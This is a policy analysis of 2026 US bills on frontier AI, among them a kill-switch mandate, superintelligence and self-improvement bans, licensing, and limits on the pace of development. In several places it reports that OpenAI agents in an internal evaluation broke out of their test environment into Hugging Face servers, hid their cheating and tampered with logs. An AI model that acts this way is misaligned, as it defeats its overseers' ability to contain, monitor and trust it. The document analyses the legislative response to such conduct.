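The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), as posted on Lieu's website, covers an AI system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices, the company offers it to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test may exclude the newest models. A model released in September 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so it could qualify in January 2027 at the earliest, and only if it earned at least $500 million in its first four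 months. By then the company might have replaced it. The government could argue that "technology" in the bill means a continuing product like ChatGPT, but the text is unclear on this point.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. They would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event count:

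- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitors
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Once the Homeland Security secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the secretary could order a proportionate response. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records, and officials could inspect its premises to verify compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the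 request would be considered denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so either fine could cost it more than shutting the system down. The fines would be a weaker deterrent for a company with many times that revenue.

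None of the four kinds of incident concerns AI research. If a model designed its successor exactly as its developer asked, the secretary could not intervene, no matter how fast the work was going. Moran had asked in 2025 about AI that builds its successors, but this bill addresses AI that acts against instructions.

### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

The bill's conditions fit what happened in July much less well than its sponsors suggest when they say it addresses the problems caused by the breach.

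| Condition in the bill | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Training worth more than $100 million | An OpenAI frontier model carried out the attack | Almost certainly |
| System offered to outsiders, with $500 million in revenue the year before | OpenAI had not released the model | Only if OpenAI's other products count |
| One of the four kinds of incident | Agents hid their cheating and interfered with logs | Probably |
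| Incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | The attack began in an internal evaluation | Probably not |

On the second condition, the government could argue that once a company qualifies through one product, its other models that are expensive to train are covered too. The bill defines a covered system by its training cost alone, and OpenAI clearly earns enough from ChatGPT to be a covered company. OpenAI would reply that the bill ties a company's duties to the system it sells.

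The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. It covers red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in one. But it also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the evaluation was still running when the agents got out. DW concluded that the bill's mechanism would not stop a product in testing.

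Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay contained. Dropping the exclusion entirely would be a mistake, because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a company that had to report each instance to the government might test less. The secretary could not make the change alone, because the bill allows annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems but not to the definition of an incident.

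The mismatch may exist because the bill was drafted before the attack became public. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That date also weakens the concern, reported in the libertarian magazine Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

The sponsors' other example does not match the bill's text any better. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The bill would let the secretary act after an incident, and a dangerous ability does not count as an incident until the system misbehaves. The release describes the bill as covering models with "insufficient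 guardrails", but the bill's text does not list weak guardrails as grounds for an order.

Even if the bill had applied, a 15-day deadline starting on July 21, when OpenAI publicly confirmed its role, would have run until August 5. A shutdown order could not have prevented the break-in, which was over before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. An order might have mattered afterwards if Hawley was right that OpenAI let misbehaving agents continue for weeks.

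### Backdoors and false baselines

CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch would be a built-in weakness, and a dangerous one once AI agents help to run banks, power grids and water systems. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device from the National Security Agency that gave the government guaranteed access to private communications. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access.

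Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would carry out any order itself, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A company that runs a model on its own computers can already turn it off, so in most cases the bill would require it to keep that ability. Disruption is the more serious danger. If a hospital or utility depends on a model, even a correct order to shut it down could do damage. The bill tells the secretary to consider this when writing the rules, and to consider whether companies should have to be able to switch dependent services to a backup or an older version.

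The article also warns that foreign governments will hesitate to depend on American agents if Washington can have them shut down. That worry is reasonable, but the June export restrictions had already given those governments reason to hesitate.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough to solve a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do no more than meet the federal standard, which he called "a sort of false baseline of safety". The first objection is strong against the emergency orders but weaker against the reports and preserved records, which would be useful even after a slow response. The second depends on companies now competing on safety, and OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents gives reason to doubt that they do.

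Thierer also described the breach as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, the bill has another weakness. Its definition of loss of control is based on goals, although it also lists some forbidden means, such as subverting a monitoring system. OpenAI had told its models to pursue advanced hacking, so it could argue that they pursued the intended goal by unintended means. Prosecutors and company lawyers could argue for a long time over whether the goal or the means had gone wrong.

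Supporters defend the bill on commercial as well as safety grounds. In Lieu's release, Mark Beall said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that customers will trust a system its maker can control. The release also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favored guaranteed shutdown capability. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI backed the bill too, but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

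## Which bills would ban superintelligence or self-improving AI?

Two proposals, both from the left, would ban superintelligence or self-improving AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause work on the largest models until a new federal department had written safety rules. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist. Both would be hard to enforce as their sponsors have described them, because nobody can prove that a machine is superintelligent before it exists, and it is hard to tell when ordinary coding help becomes self-improvement.

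### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their plan on September 3 in a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was an original House sponsor. The day after the November election, she called for a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda from day one.

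Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, defines superintelligence as an AI system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that was mediocre at law and medicine but could design and release a lethal pandemic would therefore qualify, although most researchers wouldn't call it superintelligent.

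The sponsors seem to have narrowed the proposed ban during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary from Sanders and Casar's first announcement, also covered systems that match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned something close to AGI. The later release covers only systems that are better than people, and it doesn't mention easy modification. If the bill doesn't mention it either, a company could lawfully keep a system that needed only a small change to fall under the ban.

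A proposed bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists owning and funding one, so investors as well as engineers could face penalties.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. HK01's list includes evading shutdown orders, unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. This part could matter more than the main ban, because such systems may already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents hid their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors'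 instructions. It would be hard to argue that they couldn't deceive. However, a company might be able to keep a model after training such a trait out of it, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

The pause would have the most immediate effect. It would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. The secretary of the new department would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Released products could apparently stay on the market, but read literally, these terms would also stop a company from retraining one to fix a dangerous flaw.

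The pause has no fixed length, and waiting for a whole cabinet department to fill its posts could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and did not have a Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. But a president who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill the department's posts quickly with people who would write weak rules.

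The president would appoint the secretary, and a board of experts would advise on technical questions. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

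Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside any company. Employees without decision-making power would face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, they would have to dissolve, lose their charters and stop doing business for good. American companies usually get their charters from a state, so it may be easier for the federal government to use the bill's other sanctions, which include withdrawing permission to operate and seizing intellectual property.

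### Khanna's planned bill

On September 28, Ro Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his planned bill to ban self-improving AI. He had not introduced the bill by the next day, when Stan (2026) described it in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, and it is unclear whether he has since.

The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license models, and independent auditors working inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it.

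Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. These offenses would be fairly easy to prove, since records usually show who switched something off. But in July, OpenAI's agents interfered with the logs without any employee having to disable anything. Khanna's ban on models that change their own controls might cover that conduct, but it is unclear from the summary who would be held responsible.

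The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, but prosecutors could use this provision only after the law had failed to prevent the deaths. Companies would have to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and an insurer might refuse to cover a model that it considered unsafe.

Khanna said he relied on conversations with nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on requests from AI executives. Some reports mention an "Autonomous Development Moratorium Act", but these reports are unverified because no official text seems to be available.

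| | Sanders-Casar bill | Khanna's planned bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main ban | A machine with certain abilities | An activity, AI improving itself |
| How long | Permanent, plus a temporary pause on large models | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Who decides | A cabinet secretary appointed by the president | A new federal agency, with auditors in the laboratories |
| Status | In committee in both chambers | Not introduced as of September 29 |

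A later Congress could repeal even the permanent ban, but repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Khanna's agency could lift its ban without a new law. It could do so if researchers learned to control such systems, or before then if a president who wanted faster progress put allies in charge of the agency.

### Proving that a machine is superintelligent

To convict someone of building a superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to show that the machine exceeded people "across most domains". It is unclear which people the machine would have to exceed. Some current models may already exceed the average adult in most academic subjects, but probably none yet exceeds the best specialists in most fields.

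Whoever draws up the list of domains can also affect whether an AI is banned. Suppose a regulator lists 20 fields and an AI beats people in 11 of them, which is most. If the regulator then splits one of the other nine into three narrower fields, and the AI loses in all three, it has won only half of the 22 fields and is now legal.

The Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not apply the phrase consistently. The word "recklessly" gives the Sanders-Casar bill some protection from a similar challenge, since a defendant must have known of the risk. But it also gives companies a reason not to test their models, because an executive who orders a test and learns that the next model may be superintelligent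 is in more legal danger than one who never ordered it.

Timing is a more serious problem than vagueness. A company can measure a model's abilities only after training at least part of it, so officials would probably not have proof of the crime until it was nearly complete. They would then have to supervise the destruction of a machine that might be better than they are at planning, persuasion and hacking. Most crimes can at least be punished afterwards, but a superintelligence that people could not control might leave nobody able to do so.

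Nuclear law avoids this problem by controlling uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh long before anyone has built a weapon. The Sanders-Casar bill would control computing power in a similar way. Before a training run starts, the department could check whether it would exceed 10^25 operations, without having to decide whether the resulting system would be superintelligent. However, the rule would also stop many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence.

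The sponsors also want to punish attempts, which would let prosecutors act sooner against a company that says openly what it is trying to build. Meta, for example, named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. But companies could stop using the word "superintelligence".

### Separating self-improvement from coding help

Khanna's ban could apply earlier because the activity it forbids takes place before any superintelligence exists. Auditors could also watch for that activity, but they would have difficulty distinguishing AI that improves itself from AI that helps a programmer. Both write code, run experiments and read the results, often on the same computers.

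Google's AlphaEvolve falls somewhere between the two because it devised better algorithms for problems that people had chosen. Even Anthropic's leaders use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Dario Amodei wrote that it was starting, while two of his colleagues wrote that it was not there yet. If a statute left the phrase undefined, prosecutors could quote Amodei and the defense could quote his colleagues.

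A definition of self-improving AI could depend on how much of the work AI does, but companies can't measure that consistently. It could instead depend on whether people check the work, but then it would have to say what counts as review, which the Whitesides-Harrigan monitoring bill does not do.

Congress could also forbid any large training run unless a named person had authorized it and could explain to an auditor what had changed since the last one. Because a training run is a single event, a violation would be much easier to prove than a loop of self-improvement. A laboratory could still automate nearly everything between training runs, but someone would have to understand the result before the next model was built.

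### One laboratory under both bills

A laboratory's AI might write 80 percent of the code for the next model, as is roughly the case at Anthropic, while engineers choose the goals and one of them reads every change before it goes in.

The Sanders-Casar bill's main ban would not apply, since the AI does not exceed people in most domains, but its pause would. The next model would almost certainly need more than 10^25 operations, so the laboratory would have to stop even if people had written all the code.

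Whether the AI has a banned precursor characteristic depends on the wording. Casar said the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The AI in this laboratory works with humans, but if it could finish the job unsupervised, it would have that capacity, and the laboratory would be breaking the law however carefully its engineers supervised it. Roll Call's version of the list refers to an AI that can modify its own functions, which might cover a model that edits the software tools it runs in, even with an engineer's approval.

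The laboratory would already violate Khanna's bill if the definition of recursive self-improvement includes a loop with people in it. If the definition covers only AI working without people, the laboratory would comply as long as people actually review the work.

If 20 engineers each review 50 changes in an eight-hour day, they have a little under 10 minutes for each change. If the AI then improves and submits eight times as many changes, and the laboratory hires nobody, they have 72 seconds. A person still approves every line and the written procedures are the same, but the engineers are no longer directing much. The shift from coding help to self-improvement doesn't happen on a single day, so a court would have to pick one. Auditors inside the laboratory could at least see the review times, which is a good reason to combine an activity ban with Khanna's auditors.

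### Nobody knows how to control it

The main argument for a ban is that no one has a reliable way to control a machine smarter than people. Sanders made this argument to reporters on September 23, saying that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

Some people who work at those companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

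The summer's incidents support part of this argument, because companies failed to contain the systems they have now, which is a bad sign for stronger ones. But the incidents don't show that a method of control is impossible. Meta blamed its incident on a testing misconfiguration, and better security might prevent many such failures.

The case for a permanent ban depends on that stronger claim, or at least on the claim that nobody could ever verify that a method worked. Scholz said only that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", which arguably fits Khanna's conditional ban better than the ban he endorsed. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

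Defenders of a permanent ban could reply that it rightly puts the burden of proof on supporters of superintelligence. If researchers found a way to control superintelligence, those supporters could bring the evidence to Congress and ask for repeal. Under a temporary ban, companies would have reason to keep preparing for the day it ends, and to lobby for it to end soon.

### Enforcement, China and lost benefits

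Inspectors can find the data centers where companies train large models, so a limit on computing power is enforceable at first. Like the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would become less effective as software improves. The secretary could lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the law.

The objection senators raised most often in September concerned China. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, and Khanna's bill would pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls. But American companies would have to stop before any agreement existed. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry object to this. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry sets rules for itself according to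 its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it leaves open what happens if Chinese companies continue.

The bill's pause and permanent ban would give up different benefits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialized medical systems often need far less computing power than the threshold, so many of them could continue. The pause would delay better general models, which scientists also use. The permanent ban would give up any benefits of a controllable superintelligence, which the sponsors argue nobody knows how to build. Amodei wants companies to slow down but has argued against a pause.

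Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column, says the dangers "deserve to be taken seriously" and objects mainly to the remedy. It cites a $9 billion loss at the Postal Service as a reason to doubt that Washington can manage something harder. The column acknowledges that this doesn't prove a federal AI regulator would fail. The comparison is weak because a regulator inspects other people's work and does not run a business.

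Its concern about politics is much better founded. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a member of the president's cabinet would decide which advanced models could go ahead, and could favor friendly companies or punish critics. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But fixed terms now offer less protection, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent commissions while their lawsuits continued.

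No Republican in Congress seems to have publicly supported either ban. Nathaniel Moran came close in June 2025, when he agreed that AI able to build its own successors was a critical red line, but he was asking about limits on China. Outside Congress, Steve Bannon has called for curbs on AI and, like Sanders, opposes data centers.

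## Which bills would license frontier models or limit their pace?

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license frontier models, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast companies develop them. Schiff, a California Democrat, released his bill in the week ending December 4, 2026, the same week three House members published the SAFE draft. The older and better-known FRONTIER Act would instead license private organizations to check the developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model only in an emergency. The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating recursive self-improvement, but its limits on pace probably couldn't take effect before the second half of 2028.

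### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft had six sponsors, three from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Only part of it dealt with frontier models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the largest developers would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, and CAISI would have licensed private auditors and received incident reports. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget.

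Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing earlier that week. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors called the order an important step but wrote that many people were asking whether the law could keep up. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace many state AI laws.

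According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the sponsors split up their original bill because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the rules on frontier models separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft's list of reportable incidents, unlike those in state laws, left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The July bill includes them.

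### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
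| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Undergo continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

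The sums include affiliates, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) notes, so a company could not escape by splitting into subsidiaries.

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier has to decide whether that framework is good enough. Under the bill, that means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in a listed way, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

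This test sets no fixed limit on danger. Suppose a company expects its model to save 100,000 lives through medical research, and its verifier sees a 1 percent chance that the model will kill a million people. The expected deaths are 10,000, so the model passes easily. Companies tend to expect large benefits from their products, and a verifier would find it hard to disprove those expectations in advance.

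Developers would hire their own verifiers, much as companies hire their financial auditors. The Commerce Department could revoke the license of a verifier that missed a serious weakness, but victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. The Washington Examiner column *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors private verifiers over government testers, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and that licensing would draw money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The argument about money is persuasive. But if nobody can say when a test is good enough, the Commerce Department will also struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

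The bill's emergency power is broader than the one in the kill-switch bill. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

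An order could also cover a single use, so the secretary could forbid a company to use a model for AI research but allow its other uses. The secretary would first have to show that one of the listed catastrophes was near. Rapid automated research is not on the list, so if a company's AI designed each successor faster than the last, the secretary would have no grounds to act until one of the models threatened a listed catastrophe.

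Another weakness of the House text is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold, increasingly dangerous models could fall below it as software improves, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

In July, the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called these the strongest federal rules yet proposed. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step". Four months later, the bill was the least demanding of the three proposals.

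### The three proposals compared

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the revision would let stronger state laws stand, and that its full text was still not out ten days after the summary. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

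The same day, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, is the fullest comparison of the three proposals so far and rates the SAFE draft the strongest.

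| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff | Obernolte and Trahan in July; Trahan for the revision |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Licensed verifiers that the company hires |
| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce | A Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
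| Internal use | Tests come before internal use | Approval applies to release | Covered by verifiers and emergency orders |
| State law | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand (revision only) |
| Liability | Developers answer for unintended acts of their models against others; civil penalties | Not reported | Fines of up to $1 million a day; verifiers mostly immune |
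| Start | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Not reported | Safety frameworks after a year; verifiers later |

Licensing moves the burden of proof from the government to the company. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the government finds an imminent danger. The difference matters most when officials are unsure whether a model is dangerous, which will be often if reliable tests don't exist.

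Sam Altman asked Congress to create a licensing agency in May 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says OpenAI openly argued for licenses that year, before federal policy turned against regulation. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would, in effect, formalize the testing the Trump administration already does. But that testing is voluntary, so a company can currently refuse it without breaking the law.

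Schiff wants a law because he thinks companies cannot restrain themselves while they compete. In October, MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quoted him as saying there was "too much of a collective action problem". This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but it doesn't show that a license at release is the right rule. If a company's best model is designing the next one, the company may not want to release it, and a slow approval process would give it another reason to keep the model in house.

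The SAFE draft addresses this by also requiring tests before internal use. Its liability rule would also fit the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents acted in a way OpenAI had not intended and affected a company that had not agreed to take part. The drawback is that the whole scheme depends on the government's evaluators. CAISI would have to place skilled people inside several companies at once, which is well beyond its current capacity.

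### Limits on growth

The most original part of the SAFE draft would let CAISI require a company to set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The wording suggests that the company might propose its own bound. If so, each company could set a limit on growth that it expected to stay under anyway, unless CAISI could reject the bound as too loose.

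A limit on capabilities would be the most direct way to slow progress and the hardest to apply. As with a ban on superintelligence, a model that breaks the limit will already exist by the time anyone can measure it. A company could also break the limit by accident if a new model's capabilities jump more than expected, as those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. CAISI would then have to decide whether the company must delete the model, lock it away or wait. Companies would have a reason to make a model look weaker in tests than it is.

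Limits on inputs are easier to check in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested one such limit, a cap on computing power for AI research, but it is hard to decide what counts as research. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending includes money for security and evaluation, so a cap that used this definition would also restrict safety work. If CAISI exempted safety work, companies would have a reason to label more of their research as safety work. Software efficiency has also roughly tripled each year, so a fixed cap on computing power would still allow about three times as much effective computing a year later.

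The phrase "meaningful human oversight" is vague, but the word "specified" could let CAISI define it with a number. If CAISI required people to read 1 percent of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags, for example, the company's staff would have to read about 1,000 a week, twenty times as many as in August. The rule would slow research only slightly at first. But to keep adding agents, the company would have to hire more readers, so the growth of its research would again depend partly on people.

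The draft would allow but not require CAISI to set such limits. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN, and his appointees would run CAISI until January 2029.

### Is it the first bill on self-improvement?

Other proposals addressed pacing or recursive self-improvement before the SAFE draft, so Hashim and colleagues are literally wrong to call it the first bill that directly tackles them. The Whitesides-Harrigan monitoring bill dates from August and, according to a release from Rep. Whitesides's office, would track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". The Sanders-Casar bill of September would impose a pause, an extreme way of limiting pace, and Ro Khanna announced his plan to ban self-improving AI the same month. The SAFE text is a discussion draft, so strictly it isn't a bill yet.

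The SAFE draft seems to be the first proposal in Congress that would let a regulator set a pace between a full stop and no limit, and change it as the evidence changed. The Whitesides-Harrigan bill would only collect information, while the Sanders-Casar bill and Khanna's plan would impose outright bans. The SAFE draft is also the only proposal to limit self-improvement that has a Republican backer.

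### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE draft's duties would begin 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, which is very unlikely, they would start in July 2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher and after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman one. If it passed in July 2027, which would still be quick for such a bill, they would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. In that case, Trump's officials might never have to decide whether to use the limits on pace.

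Hashim and colleagues treat the delay as the draft's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duty would take effect no sooner. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest companies would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first license. If the department took all 180 days and issued a license the next day, the wait would also be about 18 months.

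Some delay is hard to avoid because agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, and CAISI would have to recruit evaluators who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. But some duties need little preparation. From the first month, a company could report its computing budget or keep records of what its research agents do, and CAISI could use that information to write better limits later.

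The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its new SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, but no law backs the deadline, so it depends on the companies' willingness to comply.

### A wait between generations

On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that proposed a simpler limit. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help build the next one. This would cover the in-house period that the government's current tests miss, and outside evaluators could use the time to look for deception or sabotage.

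To illustrate how much a wait might slow development, suppose that each generation takes 100 days to build, work on it starts only when the previous model's wait ends, and nothing else changes. With a 14-day wait, a full cycle takes 114 days, which allows about 3.2 generations a year (365 ÷ 114). With a 90-day wait, the cycle takes 190 days, which allows about 1.9, or about 40% fewer.

The wait matters more as AI speeds up the building. The table gives the number of generations a year for three invented building times.

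| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 days | 7.3 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If building became ten times faster, a 90-day wait would reduce the increase in the number of generations from tenfold to about twofold. Even if building took no time, there could be no more than about four generations a year. This is the best argument for the rule, because smarter software can't shorten a fixed wait.

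Several things could defeat the waiting period. Most obviously, the previous model keeps working while the new one waits. Suppose the new model could build its successor in 100 days and the older model works at half that speed. During a 90-day wait, the older model does 45 days' worth of the work, so the new model needs only 55 more days to finish. The cycle then takes 145 days, which allows about 2.5 generations a year, and the older model does much of the work on the successor before anyone has finished testing the new model.

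The wait also limits how often new generations arrive but not how much each one improves on the last. A company could save up its improvements and put them all into the next training run. Fewer, larger steps might be more dangerous, since testers would have less experience with similar models.

Much would depend on what counts as a new model. Developers update their models constantly, and a wait after every update would delay security fixes. If small updates were exempt, a company could improve a model in many small steps without ever triggering the waiting period. What counts as helping to develop a successor is just as uncertain. During the wait, a model might write no code for its successor but still fix software that the research team uses, or produce data that is later used in training.

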